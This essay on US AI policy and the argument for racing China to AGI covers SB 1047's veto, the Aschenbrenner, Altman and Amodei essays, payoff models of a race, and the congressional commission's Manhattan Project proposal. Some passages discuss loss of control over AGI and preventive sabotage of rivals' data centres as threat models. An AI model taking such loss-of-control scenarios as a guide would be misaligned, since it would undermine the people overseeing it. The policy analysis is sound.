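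The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun objected that the bill regulated AI models instead of their use. Fortune (2024) reported in July that opponents warned developers would be afraid to release models openly if they might be liable for what strangers did with them. California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill. Effective accelerationism had a small presence among the opponents. The technology chief of Extropic, the startup of the man behind Beff Jezos, signed an *Open Letter* asking for a veto.

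Campaigners against the bill constantly cited competition from China. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its August letter, the firm wrote that Chinese companies were catching up fast and that developers might leave for other states and countries, including China. A move to China seems implausible, since American export controls were keeping advanced chips out of the country. A more plausible worry was that American companies would stop releasing open models and Chinese models would replace them.

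OpenAI (2024) made a more moderate version of the argument in a letter of 21 August opposing SB 1047. It supported the aim of safe development, but wrote that the consequences for "competitiveness and national security" meant that only the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. It argued that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024) that the company had not criticised a single provision of the bill. The bill also had support from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. OpenAI was asking California to leave regulation to Congress, which had passed no such law. A year later, OpenAI (2025) made the China argument to the state again.

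Legislators were not persuaded, and the bill passed each house by about three to one in late August, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side. The blog also reports a poll, worded jointly by both sides, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

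These complaints conflict, since one calls for covering more models and the other for requiring less of the ones covered. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody in the debate had wanted the bill to reach small models, and that rules on use would do little to stop a terrorist who modified a model to build a weapon. It suggests, without direct evidence, that Newsom was returning a favour to Ron Conway, an investor who had helped him survive a recall election. Newsom did say publicly that month that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

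Newsom did not mention China in the message. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who thought the state had no role in national security matters, which had been OpenAI's main argument. The campaign against the bill succeeded, but Newsom did not adopt its language about a race with China, at least in public. His concern for innovation centered on California, and he opened by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

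He then asked a group of experts to propose better rules. Li, an opponent of the bill whose AI startup had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), had a leading role. By December Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had opposed the bill most loudly, said he was tired of investors leading the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). In 2025 his firm nonetheless helped fund a much larger political committee for AI, and California passed a narrower safety law.

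### Whether abundance opposes safety

Abundance is a political programme to remove obstacles to building housing, energy and technology. Its best-known statement is *Abundance*, a book that the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson published in March 2025. They argue that American liberals spent half a century writing rules to stop bad projects and ended up stopping good ones too. Zoning keeps new homes out of the cities with the best jobs, and environmental reviews and lawsuits delay solar farms, power lines and railways for years. Klein and Thompson want government to give permits faster and get better at building things itself.

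They want clean power so plentiful that nobody has to ration it. AI has a minor part in the book. In its opening sketch of life in 2050, AI has made work productive enough to shorten the working week, and the public shares the profits because AI draws on everyone's knowledge. None of this commits them to a view on whether companies should test powerful models. Klein had taken the danger seriously in a March 2023 New York Times column, writing that society must either adapt much faster or decide together to slow AI down.

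The accelerationists were already using the language of abundance before Klein and Thompson's book. Andreessen's manifesto, published 17 months earlier, had a section headed "Abundance", in which he wanted to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply the total by a thousand. He and Horowitz also asked for nuclear power and housing reform in the Little Tech agenda. Klein and Thompson share those aims but want a more capable state, while Andreessen counts "statism" among his enemies.

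Wiener is the best evidence that AI safety and abundance are compatible causes, because he wrote SB 1047 and is also one of California's leading advocates of building more homes. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill, made a similar point after the veto in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He described the safety movement as broadly techno-optimist and "anti-stagnation", and feared that defeat would push it to ally with people who simply dislike technology.

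The book's argument still partly conflicts with AI safety measures. Its central complaint is that well-meant procedures pile up until nothing gets built, and audits and published protocols are procedures. A legislator who accepts that argument about housing may apply it to AI without asking whether testing a model's ability to help make biological weapons is comparable to holding a hearing about a block of flats. Faster permits for power plants and transmission lines would also speed up the building of data centres, and so AI development, whether or not anyone has made the models safer.

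## The 2024 essays that called for winning a race to AGI

Marc Andreessen urged the United States to race on AI because he thought most of the dangers were imaginary. During 2024, three people from the leading AI companies argued for winning the race for a nearly opposite reason, that AI would soon be powerful enough to determine which governments run the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June, Sam Altman wrote an article for the Washington Post in July, and Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. Altman and Amodei had both signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. Readers could accept their argument and still worry about catastrophe, so it could reach people whom Andreessen could not.

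### Three versions of the argument

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised his book-length essay for general readers that month, including his warning that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to Beijing within 12 to 24 months. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the essay was reportedly influential in US policy circles.

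Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence soon afterwards. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he used the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead in 1991. He thought nuclear weapons would not protect the side that fell behind, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

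Aschenbrenner did not trust a company with a weapon as powerful as superintelligence. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be in charge by 2027 or 2028, with the laboratories merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He wrote that the special governance structures of AI companies had "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably a reference to OpenAI's board. He presented the government takeover mainly as a forecast, though he also called it the only sane option.

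Altman's article was much shorter and less specific. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power, and he cited China's aim of leading the field by 2030. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms.

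Amodei devoted most of his essay to the good AI could do in medicine, mental health and poor countries. In the section on peace and government, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to pressure rivals and offer them a share in the benefits of AI, until they did better by joining than by competing. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that democracies could turn their superiority into "a durable advantage" and reach an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

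Put together, the case has five steps:

- AGI is near.
- Progress may then be sudden, because AI will do AI research.
- The first country to arrive gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- China will compete.
- Democracies must therefore stay ahead.

All three authors accepted the last step but relied on the earlier steps to different degrees. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months might decide the contest. Amodei expected slow experiments and institutions to hold back even very capable AI, and Altman did not claim that a short lead would let one country disarm another. They also disagreed about who should build the winning systems. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to run the project, while Altman and Amodei led companies that stood to gain from the policies they proposed.

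Aschenbrenner and Amodei also stressed catastrophic risk. In a chapter summary reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called controlling superhuman AI an unsolved but solvable problem and wrote that failure "could easily be catastrophic". Amodei wrote that most people underestimated both how good AI could be and how bad its risks were. Altman brought up safety mainly as a subject for the new international norms.

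### Whether AGI is near and progress will be sudden

In August 2024, Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection has since weakened. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the essay's dated forecasts against later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues could write that AI coding agents played a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this was arguably an early stage of self-reinforcing progress.

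Whether progress will become sudden is harder to settle. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the opposing argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. The leader then has to work harder for each gain than its followers, who can also train their systems on the leader's output. The best reply on Aschenbrenner's side is that AI may discover better algorithms, which would bring large gains without much more hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, though those gains might diminish too.

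Their stronger objection holds even if progress is explosive. Very fast progress leaves less time for checks, which makes loss of control more likely. A government that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage, so the faster progress is, the less safe it is to assume that any human government will win.

### Whether the winner could dominate

Even if one country keeps control and is ahead, its lead may be too small to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability, where a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The Gulf War is evidence about a gap of decades. Aschenbrenner can apply it to a gap of months or a few years only if he is right that a century of progress will fit into a decade.

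That prediction depends on factories as well as ideas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that armies are slow to turn such advances into dominance, partly because military strength depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that robots will build the factories. A country with thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile would hardly need a subtler advantage, but it would have to keep its lead until it had built the robots.

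A rival can also use that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the top level would stop a determined and well-funded state. If spies copy the leading model, the lead ends. A government that expects to be dominated may also sabotage or bomb data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over something that still looks harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

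Aschenbrenner saw both problems. He thought China could trivially steal the key algorithms unless security improved a great deal, which was partly why he wanted the government to take over. He also wrote that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He and his critics agree about the threats but disagree about whether the United States could secure its laboratories in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a few months of quick fixes would be enough.

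### Whether China is racing

Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", without claiming that China was already racing to build it. He described how China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing the algorithms. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version was only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip on performance per dollar. He expected electricity, more than chips, to limit the largest training sites, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

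In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, first released in 2025, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment. He nonetheless calls another part of the race argument plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, namely that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

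Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that nobody was in a real race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. States that believed the winner would dominate the world would hardly invest so little or let researchers and models move so freely.

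Aschenbrenner's best answer to such evidence about the present is that his claim is about the future. He expected Beijing to recognise the importance of AGI for the same reasons as Washington, once AI was earning enormous sums and automating programmers' work. A government that waits for proof may therefore act too late. Amadori and colleagues already count Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence, though this is one company's ambition rather than a state programme.

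But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an American sprint could itself prompt China to race, in which case the forecast of a race would help to cause it. A Chinese programme that began after an American one would fit either account, so later events may never show who was right.

### Whether an American lead would make AI safer

The argument appealed to people who feared catastrophe because a lead would give the United States time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wrote that if the lead were only two months, the country would rush towards superintelligence with no margin for caution. A two-year lead would let it use some of that time for safety, for example by delaying six months at a critical point to make sure of its systems. Once it was clearly winning, it would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous uses.

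He called the hope for an earlier treaty "fanciful", for a serious reason. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat would have gained little by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, whoever runs a secret crash programme wins everything, and neither side can safely trust the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that inspectors can find large computing sites fairly easily and that heavy sanctions could make cheating expensive. They admit that better algorithms may eventually allow powerful AI on hardware that is harder to monitor. An agreement might therefore fail after some years, but a two-year lead is also temporary.

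They also doubt that safety research can keep up in a race. Much of it consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if competition keeps developers from stopping when a model fails. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Defenders of racing can reply that researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so slowing AI also slows safety research. But technical work on control addresses only one of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. The others, which include malicious use of an obedient AGI, preventive war and a gradual handover of power to machines, require laws and agreements that take time however advanced the technology is.

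Aschenbrenner could say that he wanted a lead so that nobody would have to race at the end. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes Washington would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that an American monopoly could serve an American dictator. Aschenbrenner relied on the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders to prevent that. But he also warned that a dictator's robotic army would obey perfectly and so remove any risk of a coup, and such robots would also replace the American soldiers he was counting on to disobey.

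The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that does not depend on dominance. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that much of the danger lies in the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other, and that a faster arrival would shorten this period. But in the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that haste is already making developers cut corners, which makes accidents, misuse or war more likely.

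### Two states that can race or hold back

Much of this dispute depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. Suppose two states each choose to race or hold back. If they choose alike, they end up level, which is worth 0.5 to each. If only one races, it wins and gets 1, while the other gets 0. A catastrophe strikes both and is worth minus L to each. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both hold back, 5% if one races and 10% if both race.

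With L = 4, a state that races alone can expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75. The other results follow in the same way:

| | Hold back (L = 4) | Race (L = 4) | Hold back (L = 10) | Race (L = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Rival races | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.55 |

When L is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.05 each, although they would get 0.5 each if both held back. When L is 10, each state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. The better choice changes at L = 9. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, finds the same general pattern in a fuller model. Countries are more likely to speed up when the gains from being first exceed the perceived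 risks, and cooperation becomes more stable when they do not.

L is the difference in value between losing and catastrophe, divided by the difference between winning and losing. Someone who thinks permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction will give L a low value and want to race, even if they fear extinction as much as anyone. The estimated risk matters just as much. If racing carries a tenth of the danger assumed here, the switch comes at L = 99. Two officials can therefore agree about China and about how bad a catastrophe would be, yet recommend opposite policies because one thinks catastrophe is improbable.

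The example is heavily simplified. It assumes that both states know and agree on the odds, choose once and at the same moment, and cannot watch or punish each other. It also assumes that a lone racer always wins, spies steal nothing, holding back is perfectly safe, and no companies or third countries are involved.

It also assumes that each racer adds to the danger, so that a state can always lower the risk by holding back. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether one state races or both do, and that L is 10. If the rival holds back, a state still does better by holding back (0.5) than by racing (−0.1). If the rival races, it does better by racing (−0.55) than by holding back (−1). Each state then wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to hold back.

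Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive a game of this kind differently. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the value of racing because of its risks and doubts about dominance, and raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation has its own benefits. Their numbers only rank the outcomes, so they illustrate the conclusion without proving it. But if the ranking is right, reliable inspection could be enough to stop a race that neither side wants.

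### Tan's model of a race under shared catastrophe

The economist David Tan reaches a bleaker result. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability π it works safely and the first state to deploy takes the whole prize. Otherwise it causes damage D to each state. In this winner-takes-all case, the two positions are worth:

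- going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But going first has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each state would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

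If AGI is 90% likely to be safe and costs 1 to deploy, the suicide region runs from a V of about 1.1 to about 12 when D is 100, and up to about 112 when D is 1,000. A higher D, meaning a worse catastrophe, makes the region larger but does not delay deployment.

This depends on two assumptions. The first is that waiting does not lower the risk, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. In the two-state example, holding back did lower the risk, which is why a large enough L stopped the race. The second is that somebody will deploy. If neither state does, each gets zero, which is better than either position anywhere in the suicide region. Tan's result therefore applies to states that each expect the other to deploy. Tan accepts that the model starts with the race already under way, so it explains why such a race would be hard to stop but gives no reason to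 start one.

Tan also considers the case where a state believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. The damage then no longer cancels out and becomes a reason to hurry, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In that case, a serious accident that made everyone more afraid of AI could speed up the race. Tan gives Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as examples of people who justify racing in this way. Aschenbrenner belongs with them, since he feared that China would be less cautious, but Tan cites him for the view that the United States cannot let safety testing slow it down. That view is hard to reconcile with his wish for a lead long enough to allow a six-month delay.

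Tan's remedies change what the states stand to gain or lose. A regulator could make developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice D to remove the suicide region completely. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help. The other remedy is to guarantee the loser part of the prize. With the numbers above and a D of 100, that share would have to be about 48%.

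Aschenbrenner and Amodei both proposed sharing the benefits of AI with rivals. Aschenbrenner would make the offer only once the United States was sure to win, while Amodei's coalition would make it in return for rivals giving up the contest. The promise could slow a race only if rivals believed it while the outcome was still open, and it would come from a country whose leading AI thinkers said it had to win.

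## The congressional China commission's Manhattan Project recommendation, November 2024

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a government programme to reach AGI first. This brought the call to win a race to AGI, previously made in essays by people in the AI industry, into an official document. Leopold Aschenbrenner had forecast a similar project in June, but he spoke only for himself, whereas the leaders of both parties had appointed the commissioners.

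### The commission and its proposal

Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it approved permanent normal trade relations with China. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that lawmakers wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch. Under the USCC charter, the Republican and Democratic leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of the 12 members, who serve terms of about two years and have one vote each. Members must have expertise in national security and US-China relations, but they don't need any in AI. They must send Congress a report with recommendations by 1 December every year, but Congress doesn't have to act on it.

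The members in 2024 included Randall Schriver (a former Pentagon official for Asia), Carte Goodwin (a former Democratic senator), and Aaron Friedberg (a political scientist at Princeton). They held six hearings with 59 witnesses, and all 12 voted for the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It has 32 recommendations, ten of which the members considered especially significant. They voted on the report as a whole, so the result shows only that no member disliked the AGI proposal enough to reject everything else.

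In the first recommendation on its list, the commission asked lawmakers to create and pay for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the aim of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also recommended two specific measures.

Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, which makes it hard for a company to build a data centre based on a government order. A multiyear contract makes the income more certain, so the company can borrow the money to build.

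The secretary of defense would also give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings for defense orders. A supplier must fill a DX-rated order before any other order that conflicts with it. If Nvidia had too few chips for everyone, for example, it would have to supply the project before its private customers.

The commission gave no budget or deadline, and named no agency to run the programme. It also proposed no safety tests and no plan for keeping control of the resulting system. Aschenbrenner had at least wanted the United States to have a lead so that it could slow down at a dangerous moment.

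### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take it extremely seriously. The commission did not assert in the recommendation itself that China was trying to build AGI.

Evidence for the claim should be in the USCC's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter does establish that China wants to lead in AI and can mobilise for a national goal. It cites Project 596, the programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, and estimates that state-led investment in chipmaking since 2014 may have reached $197.5 billion. It also reports that Chinese commentators saw a "Sputnik moment" in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player.

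But most of the commission's findings on Chinese AI suggested that China was not about to win. The United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders said Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at two years or more. Some analysts thought two Chinese models had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures by June 2024, though American companies were by then preparing its successors.

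The commission also found that Chinese resources were widely scattered. About 50 companies were developing models, and Baidu's head, Robin Li, complained that so many models wasted computing power. The government was building a national network to pool computing capacity, with about $6.2 billion of its own money and more than $28.4 billion from other sources. The network was meant to make computing available across the country for many uses, nearly the opposite of reserving it for one project.

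The military evidence concerned narrower systems than AGI. In a sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. The largest group was for autonomous vehicles, followed by intelligence and surveillance, and only five were for command and control. The commission rightly warned that the sample was dated because it came from before ChatGPT. Even so, military uses of AI such as drones that recognise ships are a reason to worry about a war over Taiwan but provide very little evidence about AGI.

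The commissioners may have known more than they published, since they received classified briefings and could put findings in a classified annex. But Kuiken's later account of how he persuaded his colleagues makes it less likely that they based the proposal on classified information.

### Lovely's critique and the commissioners' defence

The journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique on the day the report came out. He found a handful of mentions of AGI in nearly 800 pages, all of them in recommendations that the United States race to build it. Lovely did not rule out that China was racing to build AGI too, but he asked why the commissioners had left out evidence of this if they had any.

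He also argued that China's published goals looked like ordinary industrial policy. The country's 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in current dollars. A commercial forecast already expected a Chinese market of $155 billion by then. A government that expected AGI to transform its economy would presumably have aimed higher. But the plan is weak evidence about 2024, because most people's expectations of AI had changed a great deal in the seven years since.

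Lovely then listed technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew much about AI had checked the text, but they have no bearing on what China was doing. A more serious problem is that the commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress would have been funding a race to AGI without clear criteria for when it had been achieved.

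He worried about a repeat of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and was used to justify a large build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

Kuiken and Schriver defended the proposal in a February 2025 interview with Axios. Kuiken said everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and the United States had to be the first mover. When he "put this idea on the table", he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought.

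Like Aschenbrenner's, this argument treats an American programme as insurance, so it does not require proof that China is racing. DeepSeek's new model, released the month before, had shown that Chinese developers could surprise Washington. But the same objection applies, that an American programme could prompt China to race. Chinese officials almost certainly knew of the proposal, since China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, reported it within days as a plan to compete with China. If Beijing reasoned as Kuiken did, it would assume that America was racing and start its own programme early.

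Axios also asked about the danger that people would lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" which people would have to confront. His answer addressed ownership, which matters much less if nobody can control the system. Schriver thought the Trump administration was not completely opposed to regulation, and said he would worry more if the country were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

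Kuiken's role suggests that the race framing predated the Trump administration. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, later reappointed him to the commission, according to the USCC. The 2024 report was current as of 11 October, more than three weeks before Trump won the election and three months before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

### What Chinese policy shows

The commission could have cited better evidence for Helberg's claim. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. Beijing's city government issued measures to promote the technology the following month. The Chinese phrase is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. On either reading, the Politburo's call for attention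 was much less than a crash programme.

National policy since then has been mostly about using AI. Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ Initiative in March 2024 to combine digital technology with the rest of the economy. The State Council set out the details in August 2025, with a target of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer noted that the initiative does not mention AGI. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 keeps the aim of spreading AI through the economy.

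Several Chinese company heads do want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first goal, and by September he was talking about superintelligence. A China hawk could reasonably reply that it matters little whether the ambition belongs to companies or the government, because the Chinese state can take over a private project whenever it likes.

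A state that had decided to reach AGI first would probably start by concentrating its chips. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so dividing them among dozens of companies is a poor way to win that race. Transformer found no concerted effort to pool them. This is the best public evidence against a state-led race, because such an effort would be hard to hide from the companies that lost their chips. It does not rule out a later change of policy or a small secret programme that relies on better algorithms.

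The commission was also sceptical that China would accept limits on military AI. In the technology chapter, it noted that Chinese officials had not publicly responded when an American diplomat invited China and Russia in May 2024 to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons. On 16 November, three days before the report came out, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commission had finished its text too early to include this.

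The agreement was narrow. It was not a treaty, it had no inspections, and neither government had shown any wish to let a machine make such decisions. But China had publicly accepted a limit on military AI that it had not taken up six months earlier, even as the two countries competed hard over chips.

### How well the Manhattan Project analogy fits

Kuiken compared the proposal to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which he described to Axios as contracts with industry. Companies did do much of the work on the atomic bomb. DuPont, for instance, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium. But the army directed the project, the government owned the plants, and the product had no private market, whereas AGI companies have customers, investors and plans of their own.

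The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion today. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested more than $200 billion of capital in 2024, much of it in data centres, so companies were already spending several times the project's inflation-adjusted cost each year without a federal programme. The government could more usefully have contributed what companies find hard to provide for themselves, such as protection against foreign spies and faster approval for power plants, but the commission's recommendation mentioned neither.

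The physicists of the 1940s knew what they were trying to make and could find out whether they had succeeded by testing it in the New Mexico desert. There is no comparable test for AGI. The bomb also could not pursue goals against its makers' wishes, so the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to controlling AGI.

The original Manhattan Project is in one respect an uncomfortable precedent for the commission's proposal. American leaders began it because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942, but the Allies did not learn this until late 1944. The project continued anyway, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. Supporters of the commission can argue that starting was still the right decision, given what anyone knew at the time. Opponents can answer that the project did not stop when the fear behind it proved groundless. The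 American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, partly because Soviet spies had copied the design.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who were themselves hawkish about China, raised a further objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt had led the national security commission of 2021. Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had bought a newspaper advertisement in January to tell Trump that America must win the "AI war".

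"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes rivals will not try to stop it. A rival would have good reason to do so, because it would face permanent domination if the project succeeded and might be destroyed along with everyone else if the project's makers lost control. It could begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage of training runs and cyberattacks on power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. A huge computing site in the desert would be easy to find by satellite. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

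*Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that the United States give up its own bid for AI dominance but continue to compete. It recommended making more chips at home, keeping them away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and preparing to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance.

This kind of deterrence needs a line that both sides can see. Nuclear powers can recognise a missile launch, but a training run for superintelligence may look much like one for a better chatbot. A government may therefore act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over a commercial product if it acts on suspicion. Private companies could also provoke an attack, since the same data centres would exist without a federal programme. The commission's proposal would have added a public declaration of intent. If Congress had passed a law about racing to AGI, a rival would no longer have to guess what an American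 data centre was for.

### What came of the recommendation

When the commission published its next report a year later, Congress had not created the programme. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, it instead told the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study where advanced AI, including AGI, was going and how the military should use and govern it. Congress took the possibility of AGI seriously but did not commit to a race to build it.

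None of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2025, publicly repeats the call for an AGI project. One recommendation is secret, described only as concerning competition with China in advanced technology, so the commission may have pursued the idea privately. Helberg had left, but eight of the 12 members who had voted for the 2024 report remained, including Kuiken.

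On AI, the commission now concentrated on chips. It wanted exporters to fit tracking technology to advanced chips, and proposed letting China rent access to the most powerful ones through the cloud but not buy them. It now used its most race-like language about quantum computing, where it asked for a national "Quantum First" goal by 2030. It wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build machines that can break encryption, and is probably hiding its best work. Kuiken had reasoned in much the same way about AGI, but this time the commission said it was making an assumption.

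Six days later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. He said the United States was in a race for technological dominance in AI and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order resembles the commission's proposal mostly in this language.

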